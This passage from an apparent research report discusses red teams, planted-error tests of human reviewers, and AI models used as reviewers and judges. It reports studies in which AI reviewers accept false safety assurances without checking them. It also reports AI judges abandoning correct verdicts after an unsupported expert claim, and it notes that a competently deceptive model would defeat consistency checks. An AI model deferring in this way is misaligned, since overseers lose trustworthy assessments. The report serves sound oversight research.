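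Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision. If the same holds in a headquarters, commanders may drop a red team because it makes planning unpleasant, even though it improves their plans.

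Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy was more effective than an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticized. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, so the advantage that Schweiger and colleagues found for it may not generalize.

Dissent seems to work better when the dissenter means it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group. In related work that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who heard an assigned advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

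These results are compatible because the earlier experiments tested whether assigned criticism is better than none, while Nemeth's tested whether it is as good as genuine dissent. Participants in these experiments did not have to find a false statement in a large set of records, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI outputs does. They also did not have a commander waiting for an answer.

One reason sincerity might matter is that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a sincere colleague objects to 60% of wrong assessments and 10% of correct ones (both figures are invented). An objection is then six times as likely when the assessment is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 6. An assigned advocate objects to every assessment, so the ratio is 1. Listeners can reasonably discount the advocate's objection, but they make a mistake when they discount the reasons too, because "the buyer makes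 dairy machinery" is equally good evidence whoever says it.

An organization can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can look for someone who already doubts the conclusion and give that person the time and records to make the case against it. It can also allow reviewers to report that they tried to refute a conclusion and failed, so that their objections become informative.

### What a challenge needs in order to matter

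A challenge prevents a mistake only if the team finds the fault, delivers the finding in time and gets the decision-maker to act on it. Let d be the probability that the team finds the fault in a wrong assessment, t the probability that a finding arrives before the decision-maker is committed, and r the probability that the decision-maker then acts on it. The share of wrong assessments that the team stops is

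d × t × r

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team finds 60% of faults, half of its findings arrive in time, and decision-makers act on 20% of those. The team stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%, of wrong assessments. A team that found every fault would stop only 10%. If decision-makers instead acted on 60% of the original team's timely findings, it would stop 18%, and if 90% of its findings also arrived in time, it would stop about 32%. The training that a red team school provides can therefore achieve little if nobody has to listen to the reviewers.

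Independence and access to the raw material both affect d. Reviewers who answer to the author of an assessment, or who share the author's assumptions, tend to miss the same faults as the author. Team B's members were independent of the CIA but already held a view about the Soviet Union, which shows that independence from the author is not enough. Reviewers who see only the finished report can test its logic but can't discover that it misdescribes a manifest.

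Timing affects r as well as t. Late findings lower r because a commander who has already sent aircraft has a reason to reject an objection that he might have accepted the day before. Planners often complain that red teams cause delay. Gerber answers that red teams only bring forward discoveries that would otherwise come on the battlefield, where the plan is far harder to correct. This argument is convincing for a war plan that takes months to write, but less so when a target is moving and the chance to act may disappear within the hour. In that case, a small ten-minute check may be the best available.

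Her own experience shows why r matters. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives, but they had not been ordered to write contingency plans for them, had no incentive to complicate their work and were not required to show the alternatives to the commander. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

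Gerber was a member of the team and picked two cases in which the team was right. She does not say how many of its other challenges were wrong, so her account is better evidence of how a headquarters can ignore a red team than of how accurate red teams are.

Her remedy is to require that commanders see the team's findings and that planners write down why they set any aside. She models this on Directive 203, which she says has required analysts since 2015 to document why they reject alternatives. The directive's wording is somewhat weaker, since it asks analysts to identify and assess alternatives but doesn't explicitly require them to reply to a critic.

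Planners who are required to reply can also do so by rote, writing "considered and rejected" under every objection. This would be harder if they had to cite evidence against each objection and state what new fact would change their minds. The red team should probably be allowed only a few objections per assessment, because a commander who must answer thirty will not think hard about any of them. Written replies also let someone go back a year later and count how many of the rejected objections were right.

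### What the team needs from an AI-assisted assessment

A finished report hides even more of the reasoning when an AI system helped to produce it. To reconstruct how the system reached its answer, the team needs several things from the analyst:

- every prompt, including any standing instructions that the analyst didn't write
- the system's original replies, before anyone edited or reformatted them
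- the records that the system retrieved, and access to the archive it searched
- the name and version of the model, with the date

The prompts and original replies can reveal a leading question or a caveat that was later dropped, and the archive may hold evidence that the system overlooked. The officials who planned to board the Chinese ship initially had none of this material.

The version matters because a reviewer who reruns a question may be using a different model from the analyst. For example, an analyst might ask which items on a manifest could belong to a weapons program and get the answer "centrifuge parts." Three weeks later, a reviewer might ask what the ship is carrying and get the answer "farm machinery." If the supplier updated the model in between, either the new wording or the new version could explain the change. The reviewer should first put the analyst's exact question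 to the new version. If the answer is still centrifuge parts, the wording is the more likely cause. If the answer is farm machinery, the reviewer needs the old version to find out more, so the organization should keep it available until the review is over.

Frequent updates also make it harder to judge how far to trust a system's stated confidence. An earlier section showed that checking 100 answers measures accuracy to within about nine percentage points either way. A team that can check 20 answers a month needs five months to check 100. If a new version arrives every three months, the team will never have more than 60 checked answers from the current one.

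Record-keeping rules may help reviewers get this material. According to FedScoop, the US National Archives thinks agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in making decisions. Reviewers will probably find it harder to get the underlying intelligence. The chatbot in the ship case drew on secret intercepts, and a reviewer without clearance to read them could not have checked its output against them.

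A team that asks its own questions is not very independent either if it uses the same model to search the same archive. A later section discusses AI systems as devil's advocates.

### The Pentagon's AI policy in 2026

US military AI policy in 2026 puts speed first. In a memo of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). The memo calls for an "AI-first" force, for giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, and for getting new models to users within 30 days of public release. It argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

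The memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board should not be able to waive the 2004 act's duty of alternative analysis, which is statutory, or Directive 203, which comes from the director of national intelligence. It might be able to waive a commander's local rule that a second analyst must check AI-assisted reports.

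The memo doesn't mention red teams, but it does provide for experiments, simulations and rapid feedback from operators, which can reveal that a tool works badly. The metrics it requires cover how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Unless someone also counts the errors that reviewers catch, a careful review will appear in these metrics only as a delay.

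In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May, it raised the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability of AI systems one of its four pillars, but gave no office responsibility for it and directed no money to it.

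The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the existing offices in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report reviews Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. By February, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by then, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

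GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were in early stages, and ten is a small sample of the hundreds of projects. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.

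Filling those seven posts might not have stopped the false ship report. The division works on the trustworthiness of systems across the department, and GAO does not describe the division's staff as reading individual intelligence reports. Analysts and their supervisors are responsible for checking those reports, under whatever rules apply to them.

The government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, as the first section mentioned, and its AI practices seem to vary in other ways too. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, Outlook India reports. A source also said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. Both claims come from unnamed officials in one news report. Even without a special rule for AI, Directive 203 asks analysts to describe the quality of their sources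 and consider alternatives, however they produce their work. But it was not written with chatbots in mind and doesn't tell analysts to keep their prompts.

Three Democratic senators asked in September for inspectors general to investigate the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they say strong standards should ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No review process can guarantee that. A rule specifying who must check a report, against which records, and before what kind of action would be easier to follow, and investigators could tell whether anyone had broken it.

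In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill on the commercial models the military already uses. The bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). This might help reviewers find out which model they are dealing with, but the bill mainly concerns suppliers.

### The case for red teams at every level

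Oren, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve, wants the Army to put trained red team members in divisions, brigades and battalions, not only in the highest headquarters. A search of the Army's records in September 2024 found 235 positions coded for red team training across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps' equivalent mentions it 61 times. These counts don't measure how often anyone challenges a plan.

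He would reopen a formal course and make red teaming an extra duty for people already in a unit, which avoids creating new jobs. Reviewers would also be close to the work and involved from the start of planning, which should help with access and timing. But they would be less independent. A captain in a battalion of about 600 people would be challenging the plan of the commander who decides what that captain does next, and would have to work with the plan's authors again the following day.

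Oren's evidence is mostly historical. He credits red team analysis with helping the US invasion of Panama in 1989 and the deception that kept German forces away from Normandy in 1944. Both operations succeeded, but he doesn't compare them with similar operations without it, or look at red-teamed plans that failed. His argument that AI is not ready to replace human red teams relies on a ChatGPT exercise described in the *Marine Corps Gazette* in July 2023, several generations of models ago.

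Gerber agrees that ordinary planners should learn to test assumptions, and thinks a two-hour module could be enough to start. But she doubts that every headquarters needs a permanent team. Commands that constantly revise plans for a major war, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would benefit from one, while Africa Command or Space Command might manage with outside reviewers at important moments. She wants the department to study which arrangements work, and under what conditions, before deciding where to spend money.

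## Testing reviewers with planted errors and choosing what to check

Whether a headquarters needs a permanent red team or only a short course depends partly on how many errors its reviewers already catch. Few organizations know this, because they can't count the errors that everyone missed. An organizer can avoid this problem by inserting known mistakes, called planted errors, among real outputs, because the organizer knows where they are.

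### Planting errors and taking them out again

An organizer outside the review team takes outputs that have passed a careful check and plants one error in each. In a cargo report, the error could be a wrong date, a quotation that isn't in the source, or a conclusion that is stronger than the evidence. The organizer records each error in a log that the reviewers can't see, then puts the altered outputs into the normal queue. Afterwards, the organizer counts how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how many sound outputs they objected to.

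Every planted item must then be removed before anyone can use it. The ones the reviewers missed are the most dangerous, because they have been approved and are evidently hard to notice. The safest approach is to plant errors only in copies and hold back the whole batch until the items removed match the register.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a test like this at a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing a cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted case. All had agreed in writing to take part, so reviewers can know that a test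 exists without knowing which items belong to it.

### Twelve catches out of 20

In an invented example, reviewers read 400 outputs, 20 of which contain a planted error. They catch 12 of the 20, or 60%. Because 20 is a small number, their true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the simpler formula used earlier for 100 answers:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

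With p = 0.6, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

The reviewers also find 9 real errors in the other 380 outputs. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the number of real errors is about

9 / 0.60 = 15

so they missed about 6. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 60% gives between 12 and 23 real errors, of which they missed between 3 and 14. Even that range leaves out the luck involved in finding the nine.

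The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the organizer planted obvious mistakes and the reviewers catch only 30% of real ones, there were 30 real errors and the reviewers missed 21. The choice of planted errors can change the score a great deal, since people in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most errors of understanding. The organizer can copy mistakes the AI system has made, in roughly the same proportions. But somebody had to notice those mistakes, so the score will probably still be somewhat too high.

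### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A reviewer who objects to everything catches every error, so a catch rate means little without the false alarms. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect both. As Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain, sensitivity (d′) reflects how easily a person can tell a target from its background, and the criterion (c) reflects how inclined the person is to report one. If H is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and F is the share of sound outputs they object to, the standard formulas are

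d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means reviewers object to good and bad outputs equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to object, and a negative c means they object readily.

Suppose the reviewers in the example also object to 36 of the roughly 365 sound outputs, or 10%. They are the first of three invented teams in this table:

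| Team | Planted errors caught | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Third | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The second team catches more errors than the first only because it objects more readily. It would find 12 of the 15 real errors instead of 9, but raise about 50 more false alarms. The third team is better at telling good outputs from bad.

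A team's readiness to object also affects how strong its verdicts are as evidence. An objection from the first team multiplies the odds of an error by a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.10, or 6, while one from the second multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.24, or about 3.3. An approval from the first team multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44, and one from the second by 0.20 / 0.76, or about 0.26, so the second team's approval is more reassuring.

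A team that is reluctant to flag errors may only need an assurance that nobody will punish a false alarm, but a team with low sensitivity probably needs the original records, more time or someone who knows the subject.

### Why people miss rare errors

People often miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

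How often each kind of target appears also affects how often people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts are also susceptible. In their normal work, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one test session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. They knew the session was a test, so the frequency of cancers may not be the only reason for the difference.

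False alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The formulas above give a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, with criteria of 0.2 and −0.3. The radiologists therefore seem to have been more reluctant to report a cancer in their normal work and also somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but these are rough calculations from averages over several people.

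A team that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong will probably overestimate how well those reviewers catch errors. Even the 20 planted errors in the invented example raise the share of wrong outputs from about 4% to 9%. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly to keep cancers at about 1% of the total. But all of these studies involve searching images, and the effect may be larger or smaller when people read an AI system's text.

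### Threat images in airport scanners

Many airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. The planted threat is easy to remove because it exists only on the screen.

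*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an unrealistic scene. This rose to 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those projected onto bags. In interviews, screeners gave the example of a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

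Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But a screener who learns to notice a bomb that seems to float above a laptop can score well without getting better at finding real bombs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so the contrast with 88% doesn't measure how easy the projected images are, but it does suggest that a high score on planted threats may not carry over to all threats.

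Planted errors in text can also be too easy to recognize, for example if one person writes them all in the same style. The organizer can ask a colleague to guess which outputs contain planted errors without opening any sources. If the colleague does much better than chance, the reviewers could too.

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real errors, though perhaps only those of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, mixing in extra displays that always contained a target and giving feedback on those. In one experiment, the students' hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. When the targets were T and O but only one of them appeared in the extra displays, students got better at finding only that letter. If an organizer always plants wrong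 dates, reviewers may similarly learn to check dates but still miss claims that the source doesn't support.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results. They had either two people search each image, or one person search it along with many extra images containing known targets, which kept the workload the same. In their first experiment, the odds were about 11 to 1 that the extra images made people readier to report a target, but only about 3 to 1 that they improved sensitivity. In the second, hits and false alarms both rose. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their students raised so few that a small change in readiness would have been hard to detect. An organization may still want reviewers who are readier to report errors if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

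### Training people on a tool's failures

Training can also let people see a tool fail before they start to rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but still not all of it. This is good evidence that such training makes people check more, but weaker evidence that it makes them follow wrong advice less often, because that also depends on whether they check the right things and understand what they find.

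Too many failures might put people off a good tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

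Someone who cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45 cents if they expected the tool to keep succeeding nine times in ten, and 25 cents if they expected five times in ten. So the people who saw one failure appear to have been much too wary, while those who saw five were about right. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their own ability instead of the tool's.

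Training should therefore include the tool's normal error rate, examples of its failures, and information on where they occur. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people treat wrong AI answers. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call such descriptions promising but say the evidence is limited. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems, and a planted-error test could be one way to check whether users meet them.

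### Deciding first, pausing and hearing both sides

An organization can also change the review procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Participants made decisions about nutrition, and some of the suggestions were wrong. In one procedure they decided before seeing the suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

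These procedures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than adding an explanation did, though people still accepted some. The procedures were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions. An organization that asks its staff which procedure they prefer may therefore end up with the least effective one.

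A pause probably helps only if the reviewer can put the time to use. According to Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before they answer has not eliminated the extra misses in searches for rare targets. People waiting for an AI's suggestion can work out their own answer, but those who have already searched a picture may do nothing more until they are allowed to respond.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of scalable oversight, or how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. Both used two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, a constructed language. The AI's answer was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. All participants gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, so neither study tested whether making an estimate first helps.

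In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each and could discuss them with a chatbot. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read the AI's answer and then had about 20 minutes to do research online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide them.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Without the extra help | With the extra help | AI alone |
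|---|---|---|---|
| First study (arguments for both answers) | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Second study (questions to guide research) | 74% | 73% | 75% |

Neither kind of help significantly changed overall accuracy, and no group did better than someone who accepted every AI answer. The questions were deliberately hard for non-experts, whose unaided guesses in the first study were right only 55% of the time.

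Arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated. The arguments also worsened the average Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376, where lower is better. (These scores seem to count both possible answers, which would double the scale used earlier.) Without the arguments, people deferred to the AI more confidently, which improved their scores because the AI was right three times out of four.

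In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, combined its answers to different questions, or did both. These methods work only if the system is inconsistent, and Recchia and colleagues warn that they would probably fail against a system that has consistent false beliefs or deceives competently.

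The second study was expensive, taking about 1,700 hours of research at 20 minutes per question and paying the freelancers $17.50 for each question. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence in the AI rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, but it rose in both cases. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, with people becoming more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

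The AI-written questions may have failed partly because they weren't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. In the first wave of participants, those who got the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered a bonus for correct answers, but that wave was smaller.

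Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer kept the others from scoring higher. Still, the result is a reason to give one reviewer the question and the records without the answer, much as a blind analysis hides the result from the analyst.

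### Choosing which outputs to review

Reviews this slow can cover only some of a system's outputs. The earlier rule for deciding whether checking is worthwhile also works for one output at a time: the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the harm must exceed the cost of the review. A planted-error test can supply the chance of catching it. This table applies the rule to invented cases, with harm and cost both converted into minutes of work:

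| Output | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Harm | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that could lead to boarding a ship | 5% | 60% | 10,000 | 300 | 60 |
| Translated phone call, reviewer doesn't know the language | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Same call, reviewer knows the language | 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Notes of a routine meeting | 30% | 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 5 |

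The meeting notes are the most likely to be wrong, but they aren't worth checking because an error in them does little harm. The phone call is worth checking only if the right person checks it. When there isn't time to check everything that passes the rule, reviewers can start with the item that has the largest expected saving per minute of checking, which here is the ship alert. Measuring the harm of a wrongful boarding in minutes is crude, and the figure should include harm to people outside the organization.

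The rule leaves out false alarms, which is reasonable if somebody can resolve them quickly. Otherwise, the reviewer should subtract the expected time lost to them. If reviewers object to 10% of sound alerts and each mistaken objection wastes 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.10 × 1,000, or 95 minutes. The ship alert is still worth checking, because 300 minus 95 is well above 60.

The chance of error is often a guess, and a reviewer may guess too low for conclusions that everyone expected. To avoid the one-sided checking described earlier, the organization can reserve some time to check a random sample that a computer draws from all the outputs. The sample should include outputs in which the system reported nothing wrong, since omission errors begin with those outputs. Reviewers shouldn't know which items came from the random sample, or they may read them less carefully.

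Suppose the rule leaves 1,900 outputs unchecked in a month, and reviewers find errors in 3 (5%) of a random sample of 60. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the true rate is about 8%, or roughly 160 wrong outputs. This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the 5% figure alone runs from about 2% to 14%. But if the organization had assumed an error rate of 1%, it has good reason to raise that figure and apply the rule again.

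Finding no errors in the 60 would not show that the rest were sound. If 8% of the outputs were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of the errors they saw, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Random samples are even less useful for very rare errors. In the ship-screening example at the start, the tool passed almost 95,000 ships, 10 of them guilty, and a random 60 would have less than a 1% chance of including a guilty one. To test whether reviewers would notice such a ship, the organization would have to plant one.

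## Using AI systems as reviewers

People have time to check only some of an AI system's outputs, but a second AI system could read all of them fairly cheaply. Whether that helps depends on how many errors it catches, how many false objections it raises, and whether it has the same weaknesses as the reviewers it replaces.

### Four ways to use a model as a reviewer

In the simplest arrangement, critique, a second model receives the question, the first model's answer and the supporting records, and lists the problems it finds. A person then decides which objections to accept. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. People inserted bugs into code and wrote descriptions of them, and the model learned to write similar critiques. It caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs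 that didn't exist. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone.

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. Each reads the other's argument and replies, and after a few rounds a judge who knows less than the debaters picks a winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, while a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Debates helped both human and AI judges choose the right answer more often. As the previous section described, Recchia and colleagues had less success with arguments for both answers.

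A model can also play devil's advocate in a human group. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with the help of an AI recommendation while a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it. Because the model, like a person in that role, is assigned to object, only its reasons count as evidence.

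Finally, a model can fill in the matrix for a structured technique such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It receives the hypotheses and the evidence, scores each cell, and quotes the passage behind each score. An ordinary program adds up the scores, and a person checks the cells that decide how the hypotheses rank.

### Errors caught and false objections

For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and had AI reviewers look for them. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors on 24 papers. It found 85% of those in experimental design or analysis, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign. Six models together caught 83.3% of all the errors. An AI model had written the errors, so the test may favour mistakes that other AI models notice easily. Using six reviewers also adds together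 their false objections, which the researchers could not count without experts to judge every comment.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI models as reviewers of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Depending on the reviewer and its instructions, a single review caught 20% to 40% of the errors on average, and 65% to 79% of its objections matched none of them. The paper is a single-author preprint. It used a program to match objections to errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

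Unmatched objections may still be correct, because the material may contain real faults that nobody planted. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents debate a paper's weaknesses. Its developers examined 100 objections that matched no known limitation. They classed 13 as plainly incorrect and 20 as repeating something already acknowledged in the paper, and thought the other 67 were valid or at least plausible. They were judging their own system, so the true share of bad objections may be higher.

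Other tests include sound cases, which makes false objections easier to count. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models pointed out false premises in requests for recommendations. The models caught 49.45% of the flawed requests and wrongly criticized 0.55% of the sound ones. The signal detection formulas in the previous section give a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of about 1.3, so these models could tell flawed requests from sound ones but were very reluctant to object. An objection would multiply the odds of a flaw by about 90, while the absence of one would only halve them.

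Models that object more readily also flag more correct work as wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that name the right case but point to the wrong passage. On one dataset, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these errors, and higher catch rates came with more false alarms on valid citations. *MMPCBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off with inputs that combine text and images.

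### Trusting a tool's assurances

AI reviewers can themselves show a form of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models could identify security vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, using pairs in which one function was vulnerable and the other was repaired. The models also received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The code contradicted every false note.

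The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. The model deepseek-chat identified 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models in a later replication lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

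deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but during an audit it often failed to check. An alarm seems to prompt the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. The effect varied between models, and one that called nearly every function vulnerable was hardly affected by either kind of false note.

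Liu and Gao also tried a commit-first procedure, in which the model judged the function without the notes, then saw them and reconsidered. Deciding first had made people in the earlier experiments less likely to accept wrong suggestions. With the model, it improved accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because they tested the procedure only on the data they used to choose between methods, not on the final test set.

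Rewording the assurances as claims to verify initially raised accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step was more reliable. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and a second call audited the function with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Another model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

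### Deferring to an earlier verdict

A reviewer that can inspect the evidence should have less need to trust claims about it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that had to decide whether another AI system had completed a task. Depending on the task, the judges could run code, query databases, open files or search the web. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessments with an added sentence attributing the opposite verdict to an expert. Automatic tests determined the correct verdicts.

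| Judge | Accuracy without the claim | Correct verdicts that the claim overturned | Accuracy after those reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 51% |

The third column pools the published counts for five sets of tasks. The abstract gives a maximum of 40%, which fits these overall rates, but the rates for single sets range from 3% to 77%. The 77% rate is based on only 47 verdicts (36 of 47). Sonnet's rate may be low partly because it had produced the work it was judging in two of the five sets. On average, the models abandoned 11% of their correct verdicts even after a hedged remark from someone who claimed no authority.

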